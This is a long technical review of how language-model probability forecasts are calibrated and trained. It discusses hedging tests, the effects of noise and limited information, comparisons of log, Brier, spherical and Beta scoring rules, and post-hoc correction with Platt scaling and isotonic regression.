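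One statistical test for hedging is to push every forecast away from 50% and see whether the scores improve. Alur and colleagues did this with forecasts on ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions drawn from prediction markets and public datasets. They used a form of Platt scaling that multiplies the log odds by a constant, in their case √3, so that a forecast of 60% becomes 67%, 75% becomes 87%, and 95% becomes 99.4%. The Brier loss fell from 0.1140 to 0.1076, as it should if the original forecasts were too close to 50%.

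However, each of these forecasts was the average of ten runs, and an average can be too cautious even when no single run is. Suppose two forecasters start from 50% and each finds an independent clue that justifies 70%. Someone with both clues should multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, which gives a probability of about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is 70%. In the AIA system, the runs search the news separately, so they can find different clues.

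Human forecasts also score better when pushed away from 50%. Alur and colleagues applied this push to the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and the constant that gave the best score was 1.72, almost exactly √3. Training on human ratings of text cannot explain this result in people. The need for a push may therefore come from combining forecasts and be weak evidence about the habits of language models.

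*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same firm, applied the √3 push to single forecasts by GPT-5.1 on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions.

| Forecasts | Change | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| o3, average of ten runs | pushed outward | 0.1140 → 0.1076 |
| GPT-5.1, single run | pushed outward | 0.1517 → 0.1542 |
| GPT-5.1, single run | replaced by average of ten | 0.1517 → 0.1417 |

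The push made the single forecasts worse, as the averaging explanation predicts. The models and questions also differ, so the comparison isn't decisive. Pushing the average of the ten GPT-5.1 runs would be a better test, but Yuan and colleagues do not report trying this.

The result also doesn't rule out mild hedging by GPT-5.1. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster spread its forecasts evenly from 0 to 100%, the √3 push would raise its Brier loss by about 0.0074. GPT-5.1's loss rose by only 0.0025. The comparison depends on how GPT-5.1's forecasts were spread, but a smaller push might still have improved its score. If GPT-5.1 did hedge, the prompt could be one reason, since it told the model that the scoring penalised overconfidence.

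Alur and colleagues also report that the push helped most for forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. This is weak evidence that models hedge most in those ranges, because the push is largest there. It moves a 75% forecast by 12 points but a 95% forecast by only about four.

In other kinds of forecast, models show no general tendency to state middling probabilities. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tests forecasts made a day before football matches and reports "no consistent bias" when it averages seven versions of the models. If the seven have different information, a well-calibrated average suggests that the individual forecasts are a little too extreme.

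In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 up to 16 experimental results and asked how likely a related biological hypothesis was to hold, for example that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene. Both models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier losses were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by stating 50% every time.

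Igoe and colleagues call the models "underconfident" because the hypotheses were true more often than the models predicted. This bias toward "no" differs from hedging because it makes low forecasts too extreme and high ones not extreme enough. The test design may have contributed, since Igoe and colleagues made half the hypotheses true although the data they drew on were unbalanced. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

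The same models also changed their forecasts too much when they saw new evidence. Igoe and colleagues compared each change in the log-odds of a forecast with the change in the odds that the hypothesis was true. A ratio of 1 means the changes are the right size on average. A lower ratio means they are too large, and a higher ratio means they are too small, as they would be if the models habitually hedged. Every untrained model had a ratio below 1. Qwen3-30B-A3B had a ratio of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first, so its changes were about eight times too large.

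### What noise does to a reliability diagram

Random variation in a model's stated probabilities can make its forecasts look exaggerated on a reliability diagram even when they are right on average. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 lowered its Brier loss by 0.010. The average loss of several forecasts for the same event equals the loss of their mean plus their variance, so this improvement implies that repeated forecasts of the same event had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points.

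Suppose there are four equally common kinds of event, with true probabilities of 20, 40, 60 and 80%. A model states the true probability half the time, 20 points too much a quarter of the time and 20 points too little a quarter of the time. For each kind of event, its average forecast is exactly right. The diagram sorts the events by what the model stated, which gives this:

| Stated | True probabilities of these events | Observed frequency |
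|---|---|---|
| 0% | all 20% | 20% |
| 20% | two thirds 20%, one third 40% | 27% |
| 40% | a quarter 20%, half 40%, a quarter 60% | 40% |
| 60% | a quarter 40%, half 60%, a quarter 80% | 60% |
| 80% | one third 60%, two thirds 80% | 73% |
| 100% | all 80% | 80% |

The curve is too flat at both ends, which usually indicates overconfidence. Forecasts of 100% are too high because only an upward error can produce them, and forecasts of 0% are too low because only a downward error can.

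This overconfidence is still real for someone who acts on a single forecast, since events forecast as certain fail to happen 20% of the time. Averaging repeated forecasts of the same event would bring the result close to the true probability, whereas training the model to lower all its forecasts would make averages that are already right too low. Noise could also account for some of the oversized changes that Igoe and colleagues measured, because random variation changes forecasts more than the evidence justifies.

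### Too little information can look like hedging

A calibrated model that has little information also appears to hedge. Suppose half of all events have a true probability of 95% and the other half have one of 5%, and the model has only a clue that identifies the right kind 60% of the time. When the clue points to the likely kind, the event happens with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%, so the model should state 59%. When the clue points to the unlikely kind, the probability is 41%, and the model should state that.

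The model's forecasts are calibrated, since 59% of the events it gives 59% do happen. On the reliability diagram, they lie exactly on the diagonal, bunched near the middle. A well-informed observer might still think the model is hedging, because it gives 59% to events that the observer knows have a 95% chance. But the model lacks resolution, and pushing its forecasts outward can't fix that. The √3 push would turn 59% into 65% and raise the Brier loss from 0.242 to 0.246.

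A hedging model does gain from the same push. If it states 60% for events when its information supports 80%, the push moves its forecast to 67% and cuts its regret from 0.040 to 0.017. On a reliability diagram, these events lie above the diagonal.

Noise flattens a model's calibration curve and hedging steepens it, so a model with both can appear well calibrated. Averaging several runs removes the noise and should reveal the hedging, but if each run does its own search, the average can look hedged just because the runs found different evidence. Giving every run the same articles largely avoids that problem.

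## Does the choice of rule change how models forecast events?

Turtel and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B to forecast events, each with a different strictly proper scoring rule. All five forecast better than the untrained model, and four reached nearly the same Brier loss. The choice of rule mattered most for probabilities near 0 and 1. The model trained with a rule that gives little weight to thresholds there was the weakest of the five.

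### Five copies of one model

The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, with deadlines 7 to 90 days after the forecast. One question, dated 3 December 2025, was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The model's prompt contained summaries of ten articles published before the forecast date. The model couldn't search for more evidence, so it had to reason from these summaries and write a probability.

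Turtel and colleagues used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. About 28% resolved to "yes". Each run lasted 200 steps of 32 questions, or 6,400 in all, so no model saw the whole training set. They used group-relative training without dividing by the standard deviation.

Besides the log, Brier and spherical scores, they tested two rules from the Beta family:

- Beta(2,8) has the weight 72t(1 − t)⁷. It peaks at a threshold of 12.5%, and 98% of the weight lies below one half.
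- Beta(8,8) has the weight 51,480(t(1 − t))⁷. It peaks at one half, and 96.5% of the weight lies between 25% and 75%.

Under Beta(8,8), rewards range from −0.5 to 0, and the rewards for forecasts of 1% and 10% differ by less than 0.0001 whether or not the event happens. Training on this rule therefore does almost nothing to favor one forecast over the other.

Each model forecast every test question five times, and the table averages over all these forecasts.

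| Trained on | Brier loss | Log loss | ECE | AUROC | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

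### Which differences hold up

The improvement over the untrained model is well supported. Turtel and colleagues resampled the test questions 2,000 times to see how much the differences in Brier loss depended on which questions were included. For four of the rules, the 99% interval for the reduction in loss excludes zero. For Beta(8,8), the reduction is 0.013, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.026, but the 99% interval includes zero.

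They report no such test between two trained models. Resampling questions also can't show how much the result would change if they retrained the same model with a different random seed. They did retrain with the log and Brier rules, three times each, and the table gives the lowest and highest result for each rule.

| Three repeat runs | Brier loss | Log loss | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1638–0.1670 | 0.5096–0.5184 | 0.031–0.063 | 0.735–0.743 |
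| Brier | 0.1635–0.1682 | 0.5195–0.5268 | 0.059–0.073 | 0.733–0.752 |

In the main comparison, the Brier-trained model had the best Brier loss and the best AUROC. But across the repeats, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier loss, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the average AUROC was 0.7395 for both rules.

The log-trained models' advantage on log loss held up better. Each of the three beat every Brier-trained model, although the closest pair differed by only 0.0011. If the two rules were equivalent, six runs would still separate this cleanly one time in ten. Average ECE was also lower with the log score (0.043 against 0.066), but the ranges overlap.

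The three Brier-trained repeats differ by up to 0.0047 in Brier loss. The best four models in the main comparison differ by only 0.0032, so their order means little. The Beta(8,8) model is worse than every log-trained and Brier-trained run on both Brier loss and ECE, so the gap is probably not due to chance, though Turtel and colleagues trained that model only once.

### Where on the scale the models improved

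On the reliability diagrams, the trained models generally follow the diagonal more closely than the untrained model does. They also assign low probabilities much more often. Since fewer than a third of the events happened, this suggests that the untrained model gave unlikely events too high a probability.

Turtel and colleagues scored every model under all five rules. Each rule gives more weight to errors in a different part of the probability scale, so the average losses help show where the errors were. The next table shows how much training reduced each loss relative to the untrained model. Bold marks the rule a model was trained with, and the spherical loss is one minus the spherical reward.

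| Trained on | Log | Brier | Spherical | Beta(2,8) | Beta(8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | **8.1%** | 11.2% | 12.5% | 6.9% | 15.7% |
| Brier | 7.2% | **11.4%** | 13.1% | 6.7% | 16.9% |
| Spherical | 5.6% | 9.7% | **11.5%** | 4.7% | 15.7% |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.5% | 9.9% | 11.3% | **6.0%** | 14.6% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.9% | 7.0% | 9.3% | −2.4% | **14.2%** |

Every model improved most on the Beta(8,8) score, so most of the benefit went to people with thresholds in the middle of the scale. The log-trained model's five gains fit a simple pattern in which training reduced the loss from decisions equally at every threshold between 25% and 75%, and nowhere else. Under that pattern, a Brier gain of 0.0208 would come with gains of 0.046 on the log score, 0.026 on the spherical, 0.006 on Beta(2,8) and 0.020 on Beta(8,8). The actual gains were 0.045, 0.026, 0.007 and 0.020. Other patterns could produce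 similar numbers, but we would expect this one if the untrained model often hedged by stating something like 50% for events that happen a quarter of the time.

As its weights would suggest, the Beta(8,8) model improved substantially at middle thresholds, but it barely improved on the log score and became worse than the untrained model on Beta(2,8), which mostly counts thresholds below 30%. However, it was no better at middle thresholds than the other models, and it had the smallest gain of the five on its own rule. In this run, ignoring the ends of the scale reduced accuracy there and gave no advantage elsewhere.

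The Beta(8,8) model's Brier loss is 0.0078 higher than the log-trained model's, and most of that gap seems to come from worse calibration. The square of a model's ECE is the smallest miscalibration, on the Brier scale, that could have produced that ECE. It is 0.0091 for the Beta(8,8) model and 0.0019 for the log-trained one, a difference of 0.0072. The two models also have nearly the same AUROC.

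The losses don't directly show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Training on Beta(8,8) does little to correct hedging left over from the untrained model, such as a forecast of 15% when 5% would be right. It does just as little to correct new overconfidence, such as a forecast of 1% when 12% would be right. I think new overconfidence is more likely to explain the worse Beta(2,8) score, because leftover hedging alone would not have changed that score.

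### A test at the ends of the scale

Comparing the gains on the log and Brier scores can show whether training made a model worse at some thresholds, even if both average scores improved. The log weight is at least 4 at every threshold, and the Brier weight is always 2. If training did no harm at any threshold, the log gain would be at least twice the Brier gain. If it is less than twice, the trained model is worse than the untrained one at some thresholds, most likely near 0 or 1, where the log weight is far above its minimum.

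| Trained on | All forecasts | Median of five forecasts | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.18 | 2.22 | 2.10, 2.19, 2.24 |
| Beta(2,8) | 1.97 | 2.01 | none |
| Brier | 1.88 | 2.13 | 1.65, 1.73, 1.80 |
| Spherical | 1.72 | 1.63 | none |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.38 | 0.30 | none |

Every log-trained run is above 2, and every Brier-trained run is below 2 when forecasts are taken individually. This measure separates the two rules more clearly than any of the published metrics. Taking the median of five forecasts raises the Brier-trained model above 2, so at least part of the harm probably comes from occasional extreme forecasts that the median discards.

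The spherical and Beta(8,8) models remain below 2 either way. This fits the theory, because these are the two rules whose weights peak at one half and fall towards both ends of the scale. The evidence is limited, because a few surprising outcomes among 965 questions can shift the log loss noticeably, and each model comes from one run.

### Bias, information and noise

Two models can have the same Brier loss for different reasons. One may give every event slightly too high a probability, while the other is right on average but changes its forecast in response to irrelevant details. The bias-information-noise (BIN) model, published in 2021 by Ville Satopää, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues, estimates how much each kind of error contributes to the loss. Satopää and Tetlock also co-wrote the comparison by Turtel and colleagues.

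In BIN, each event has a hidden number drawn from a normal distribution, and the event happens if that number is above zero. The forecaster sees an imperfect signal of the number and converts it into a probability. The signal can be flawed in three ways:

- Bias shifts the signal up or down for all events, so the forecasts are too high or too low overall.
- Limited information means that the signal captures only part of what determines the outcome.
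- Noise is variation in the signal that has nothing to do with the outcome.

Turtel and colleagues fitted this model to the forecasts and outcomes, then estimated how much the change in each component reduced the Brier loss. The figures below are percentages of the untrained model's estimated loss, and a negative figure means the component got worse.

| Trained on | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
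|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 8.1 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.8 |

Lower bias accounts for more than half of the gain under every rule. This is consistent with the shift towards lower forecasts, so much of what the models learned was a general correction rather than better judgement about particular events.

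The noise figures match the weights quite well. The log score, which penalizes extreme errors most heavily, produced the least noisy model, and Beta(8,8), which hardly penalizes them, produced the noisiest. The log-trained model is also the least noisy when Turtel and colleagues use a single forecast per question or the median of five. The Beta(8,8) model is again the noisiest with single forecasts, but with medians it is level with the spherical model. The smaller noise figures are less reliable. The spherical model's figure, for example, is +1.1 with single forecasts and −1.5 with medians.

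The repeat runs support the contrast between log and Brier. Compared with the log-trained models, the Brier-trained ones gained 2.5% from better information but lost 1.2% to bias and 2.3% to noise. The extra noise could explain why the two rules had the same average AUROC, since noise disrupts the ranking that better information would improve.

The BIN estimate of the probability of each of these differences is above 99.9%. I would not read that as the chance that another set of runs would show the same pattern, because the comparison uses only one value each for bias, information and noise under each rule and doesn't measure how much those values vary between runs.

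If the contrast is real, it matters for how people use the forecasts. Asking the model several times and combining the answers can remove some noise, which favours the Brier-trained model. Taking the median of five forecasts reduced that model's loss by 0.0038, compared with 0.0026 for the log-trained model. Low noise matters more to someone who acts on a single forecast. However, repeated sampling removes only the noise that changes between samples. If an irrelevant detail in the prompt shifts every forecast in the same direction, it shifts the median too.

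### What else differed between the runs

The models also learned to write responses of very different lengths. The Beta(8,8) model averaged 2,692 tokens per response, more than seven times as many as the spherical model. The Brier and Beta(8,8) models had the largest information gains and also wrote the most. Their gains could come from longer reasoning rather than from the scoring rule itself, and the longer reasoning could be an accident of the training run. Comparing the models at a fixed response length would help separate the effect of the rule from the effect of length.

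The rewards also had different scales. Between the clipping limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, the log rule's weight totals about 13.8, compared with 2 for Brier and spherical and 1 for the two Beta rules. Turtel and colleagues used the same learning rate for all five rules without tuning it for each one. Some optimisers cancel most of an overall difference in scale, but a weak result for Beta(8,8) could still partly reflect unsuitable settings. Because of the clipping, the experiment may also understate how strongly an unclipped log reward would discourage extreme errors.

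Most events here didn't happen, which favoured Beta(2,8) because it puts most of its weight on low thresholds. On questions that usually resolve to "yes", most forecasts should be high, where the rule puts little weight.

Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs. According to its *Our research* page, the company turns its methods into models that businesses run in production. It has an obvious interest in showing that training on outcomes works, but less interest in which scoring rule performs best. The authors published the repeat runs that undercut the Brier-trained model's lead, although the abstract still reports that lead, with a warning about single seeds. They built the questions with the company's proprietary software, which makes exact replication harder for outsiders.

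### Other forecasters trained on scoring rules

Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, trained the same GPT-OSS-120B model on about 10,000 questions for *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026). Its researchers chose the Brier score because they found training more stable with it than with the log score. They suggest that its limited range makes the updates less variable. This is plausible, but they don't report results for a log-trained model.

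The final models in Turtel and colleagues' repeat runs show no sign of such instability. Brier losses varied slightly less across the three log-trained runs than across the three Brier-trained ones. Clipping may have helped. Mantic's setup also differed in that its model combined several probability distributions to describe when an event might occur, and the system calculated the forecast from those.

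Training raised Mantic's model from 38.6 to 45.8 on a rescaled log score, where 0 means always saying 50% and 100 means perfect foresight. The trained model scored slightly higher than leading general-purpose models on the same questions. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, training raised the score by only 3 points, so in this case the gain from the reward depended partly on the research and tools.

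Ye and colleagues provide a second direct comparison of Brier and log, though they designed the experiment to study normalisation. Their results without normalisation conflict with those of Turtel and colleagues. After 39 training steps, the Brier-trained model had a lower Brier loss (0.673 against 0.687) and a lower log loss (1.515 against 1.542) than the log-trained model. These Brier losses add up the errors over all the possible outcomes of a question, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

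Part of that lead comes from formatting. The log-trained model produced 13 unusable responses out of 3,188 and the Brier-trained model produced three, and every unusable response received the worst possible score. Without them, both gaps shrink to about 0.010. Ye and colleagues didn't test whether the remaining difference could be due to chance. Their log reward also had the floor that makes it slightly improper, and most of their test questions had more than two possible outcomes. The two experiments don't establish that either rule generally produces better forecasts.

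Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of reward in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. Their model, OpenForecaster, names what will happen and gives a confidence u in that answer. Ye and colleagues give the reward as 2 − (1 − u)² for a right answer and −u² for a wrong one. This is the Brier reward plus two points for being right, so stating the true probability is still best. The trained model had 8 billion parameters and forecast as well as the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Training improved both its accuracy and its calibration.

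When Ye and colleagues applied this method to GLM-4.5-Air, the Brier loss improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other. They attribute the weaker results mainly to training on fixed articles, after which the model searched less. The scoring on the second benchmark may also have contributed. OpenForecaster states a probability for only one outcome, so Ye and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes, even when some were much more likely than others.

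Longer training could reveal differences that the 2026 comparison by Turtel and colleagues was too short to show. In *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), an earlier paper by Turtel and others, a 14-billion-parameter model matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 and became much better calibrated. But according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the forecasts of models trained on outcomes can drift towards 0% or 100% if training continues long enough. This may be because a model trained repeatedly on the same questions can learn their outcomes, and every proper rule rewards the matching forecast of 0% or 100% when the outcome is known. None of the five models in the 2026 comparison was trained on the same question more than once.

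Conversely, Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewards based only on outcomes can, in some setups, encourage a model to learn little more than how often events happen. The models trained by Turtel and colleagues avoided this. Their Brier losses of 0.165 to 0.173 are well below the 0.204 that a constant forecast of 28.5% would have received. However, their AUROCs rose only from 0.725 to between 0.735 and 0.751, so training under every rule improved their calibration much more than their ability to tell which events would happen.

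## Which weights suit which use, and can the numbers be corrected afterwards?

If a developer knows the thresholds at which people will act, it seems natural to train the model on a scoring rule that gives those thresholds the most weight. Often the developer doesn't know them, and then a general-purpose rule is safer. With either rule, a curve fitted to past outcomes can later correct many of the errors in the model's stated confidence, so the choice of rule matters less.

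### Two users with different thresholds

Suppose a publisher prints a model's answers unchecked only if their stated confidence is above 95%, and a factory manager orders extra stock whenever the model's stated probability of a strike is above 20%. Each loses only when an error puts the stated number on the wrong side of their threshold. The table gives the expected loss from two such errors, using the earlier scale on which a false alarm has a loss of t and a miss has a loss of 1 − t.

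| True rate | Stated | Cost to the publisher | Cost to the manager | Brier regret | Log regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0049 | 0.053 |
| 30% | 15% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0225 | 0.072 |

The Brier score penalizes the second error more than four times as heavily as the first, but the publisher would not notice the second error. A weight concentrated near 95% would suit the publisher better, and one concentrated near 20% would suit the manager.

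Users making the same kind of decision can also have different thresholds. In *Weighted Brier Score*, Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) give the example of cancer surgery, which might be worthwhile for younger patients at a 10% risk of progression and for older ones at 20%. At a predicted risk of 15%, a younger patient would then have surgery and an older one would have conservative treatment. Zhu and colleagues treat the weight as the distribution of thresholds among the patients. Beta(2,8), one of the rules that Turtel and colleagues trained on, peaks at the threshold where a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm. Beta(3,15) has the same peak but is narrower, so it suits a more uniform group of patients, or a designer who is surer of how much worse a miss is.

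A user with one threshold needs little from a model. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that cases given a probability above the threshold must turn out positive at a rate above the threshold, and cases given a probability below it must turn out positive at a lower rate than the threshold.

### Leaving out part of the scale

A designer could even give no weight to thresholds that nobody uses. The rule would still be proper, but no longer strictly proper. If thresholds above 0.95 get no weight, a model with a true success rate of 99.9% gets the same expected score for stating 0.96 as for stating 0.999. Someone who later needs a 99% threshold therefore can't rely on the model's stated confidence.

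Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) give an easy way to compute such a score in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. An evaluator replaces every stated probability outside the chosen range with the nearest end of the range, then takes the Brier score as usual. The evaluator can then convert the result into an average loss over the thresholds in that range by subtracting a term that depends only on the outcome and dividing by the width of the range.

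One test of this used four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is above a threshold, which different authorities put at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One of the models had been adapted to a 2% threshold during training. Its Brier loss over the whole scale was 0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others, but between 1.66% and 3% its average loss was 18% lower than theirs.

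Flores and colleagues intend these scores for comparing finished models. Using one as a training reward is riskier, because the reward is flat outside the range of thresholds that count. Suppose only thresholds from 10% to 30% count, and a model states probabilities between 95% and 99% for events that happen 20% of the time. The score treats all these forecasts as 30%, so they get the same reward and reinforcement learning does not push the model toward any of them. The model would score better by stating 20%, but it may never sample a number low enough to earn a higher reward. Giving every threshold at least a small weight avoids the problem.

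### When the uses are unknown

Developers of a general-purpose model rarely know who will use its probabilities, or for what. The Brier score is a reasonable default because it weights every threshold equally. It is also bounded, so a few very bad forecasts can't dominate the average. If someone records an outcome wrongly, the penalty for a 99.9% forecast is about 1 point under the Brier score and 6.9 under the log score.

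The main argument for the log score is that small probabilities can matter a great deal. An engineer designing a flood barrier needs to know whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.1%. Stating 0.1% when the truth is 1% has a Brier regret of 0.00008, the same as stating 50.9% when the truth is 50%. Under the log score, the first error has about 87 times the regret of the second.

The log score spreads its weight evenly over the log odds of the threshold. Thresholds between odds of 1 to 1 and 10 to 1 (50% to 91%) therefore get as much total weight as those between 10 to 1 and 100 to 1 (91% to 99%). The Brier score gives the first group about five times as much weight as the second.

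There is also a mathematical argument for the log score. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function*, prove that a small log regret guarantees a small regret under many other rules. Regret is a weighted sum over thresholds, so if a rule's weight is at most K times the log score's weight at every threshold, its regret is at most K times the log regret.

For the Brier score, the ratio of the weights is 2t(1 − t), which is never more than one half, so K = 0.5. A model with a log regret of 0.01 therefore has a Brier regret of at most 0.005. The same calculation gives K = 0.71 for the spherical score, 0.48 for Beta(2,8) and 0.79 for Beta(8,8). Painsky and Wornell show that a suitable K exists for every smooth proper loss that is convex in the stated probability, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. Setting K to half the rule's weight at a threshold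 of 50% is always enough. Their paper *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) extends the result to questions with more than two outcomes.

A small Brier regret does not guarantee a small log regret. If a model states 0% for an event with a true probability of 1%, its Brier regret is only 0.0001, but its log regret is infinite.

The log score's guarantee has limits too. Painsky and Wornell list values of K for the boosting rule and for a count of errors, but neither value can be right. The boosting weight grows faster than the log weight near 0 and 1, and a count of errors puts all its weight on a single threshold, so in both cases the ratio to the log weight has no upper limit. For a user with one fixed threshold, only a weaker guarantee holds. The expected loss from a wrong decision is at most the square root of half the log regret, so a log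 regret of 0.02 still allows a loss of up to 0.10.

This kind of guarantee also doesn't make the log score the best rule to train on, because a model that can't match the true probabilities may serve a particular user better if it is trained on another rule.

### A design for several possible uses

A developer may not know exactly how a model will be used but have a short list of likely uses. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a weight for this situation. Each use has its own distribution of thresholds. At every threshold, the developer takes the highest value among these distributions, then scales the resulting curve and raises any part that falls below a chosen minimum up to that minimum. The developer chooses the scale so that the total weight equals a fixed budget.

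In one of Sharma's examples, one group of users has thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 50%, and another from 75% to 100%. With a minimum weight of 1 and a total of 2, the design gives a weight of 1.75 to the first range, 3.5 to the second and 1 to the unused gap between them. Each group's regret is then at most 8/7 times the regret under the training rule. That bound is 2 for the Brier score, and 8/7 is the lowest possible for any weight with the same minimum and total. The comparison excludes the log score because its total weight is infinite.

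Sharma then tested whether the better guarantee leads to better decisions. The simulation had three groups of users, with thresholds concentrated at the low end, in the middle and at the high end respectively. Sharma trained a simple logistic model with two inputs on 1,500 cases and repeated this 20 times with new data. The model could represent the true probabilities exactly in only one of the two settings tested. The table gives the average regret of whichever group fared worst, multiplied by 1,000.

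| Training rule | Model can fit the truth | Model cannot fit the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Log | **0.268** | 17.695 |
| Brier | 0.324 | 16.965 |
| Average of the three groups, plus a minimum | 0.321 | **16.955** |
| Sharma's design | 0.302 | 16.978 |

The log score did best when the model could fit the truth. When it couldn't, the other three rules did about 4% better than the log score on decisions. The differences among those three were too small to be meaningful, even though Sharma's design had the best guarantee. Whether the model could fit the truth mattered far more than the choice of rule, since regret was more than 50 times as high when it couldn't.

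This is weak evidence about language models because the data are synthetic, the model has only three parameters, and the paper is not peer reviewed. Sharma also discloses that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex helped with the mathematics and the experiments.

### Correcting the numbers after training

A developer can correct a model's stated probabilities after training, without changing the training rule or the model. The developer collects past statements with known outcomes and fits a curve that maps stated probability to observed frequency.

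Platt scaling uses a curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

log odds of the corrected probability = a × (log odds of the stated probability) + b.

If a is above 1, the curve pushes probabilities away from 50%, which corrects hedging. If a is below 1, it pulls them towards 50%. The constant b moves every probability up or down. For example, with a = 1 and b = −1, 90% becomes 77% and 60% becomes 36%. When Yuan and colleagues applied a = √3 and b = 0 to GPT-5.1's forecasts, the forecasts got worse, but they had not fitted a to the model. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits a step function that can rise by any amount at any point but never falls.

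Correcting the numbers afterwards can bring large gains. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the Brier loss of Claude Sonnet 4's event forecasts from 0.146 to 0.129 and their ECE from 0.104 to 0.034. Isotonic regression did about equally well.

Igoe and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they corrected both trained and untrained models. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the Brier score to judge biological hypotheses. For each model, they fitted a Platt curve to half the test cases in each field of biology and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

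| Model | Brier loss | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 → 0.232 | 0.310 → 0.060 | 0.661 → 0.658 |
| The same, trained | 0.193 → 0.192 | 0.032 → 0.017 | 0.773 → 0.772 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 → 0.215 | 0.270 → 0.028 | 0.704 → 0.703 |
| The same, trained | 0.207 → 0.206 | 0.033 → 0.026 | 0.733 → 0.733 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 → 0.206 | 0.260 → 0.024 | 0.737 → 0.736 |
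| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 → 0.200 | 0.239 → 0.031 | 0.752 → 0.751 |

Training lowered the Brier loss of the model without reasoning by 0.140, but after correction the trained version leads by only 0.040. For the model with reasoning, the lead shrinks from 0.090 to 0.009. A two-parameter curve could therefore have achieved most of what training on the Brier score achieved here. The rest of the improvement comes from better separation of true and false hypotheses, which no curve of this kind can provide.

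### What a curve cannot repair

A correction curve maps each stated confidence to one new value, so it can't separate easier answers from harder ones if the model gave them all 95%. A curve that always rises also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve the trade-off between how many answers a user accepts and how many of those are wrong.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, shows that a model's confidence can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. Shen tested 11 small models on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On the science questions, Gemma-3-1B had an ECE of 0.687, which Platt scaling cut to 0.030. But the model was right only 25.5% of the time, and its AUROC was 0.516, so a reader can learn little more from its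 corrected confidence than that about a quarter of its answers are right.

The type of curve also matters. With b fixed at zero, the same model's ECE fell only to 0.262, because such a curve can't move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other. Isotonic regression lowered ECE about as much as Platt scaling, but it merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into five, which leaves users fewer places to set a threshold. Flexible methods can also fit noise in the data. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Platt scaling cut the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B on a broad knowledge test from 0.176 to 0.026, while replacing each confidence with the observed frequency in its bin raised it to 0.232.

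A change of topic is harder to correct for. If a model states 90% on two topics and is right 85% of the time on one and 55% on the other, a curve fitted to the first will lower the 90% to 85%, which is still 30 points too high on the second. Shen chose thresholds that kept errors among accepted science answers within 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points. Fitting a separate correction for each test almost removed the excess for Gemma-3-12B, but Llama-3.1-8B still got about half its accepted answers wrong. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) also reports uneven transfer between datasets and models, though for confidence computed from token probabilities.

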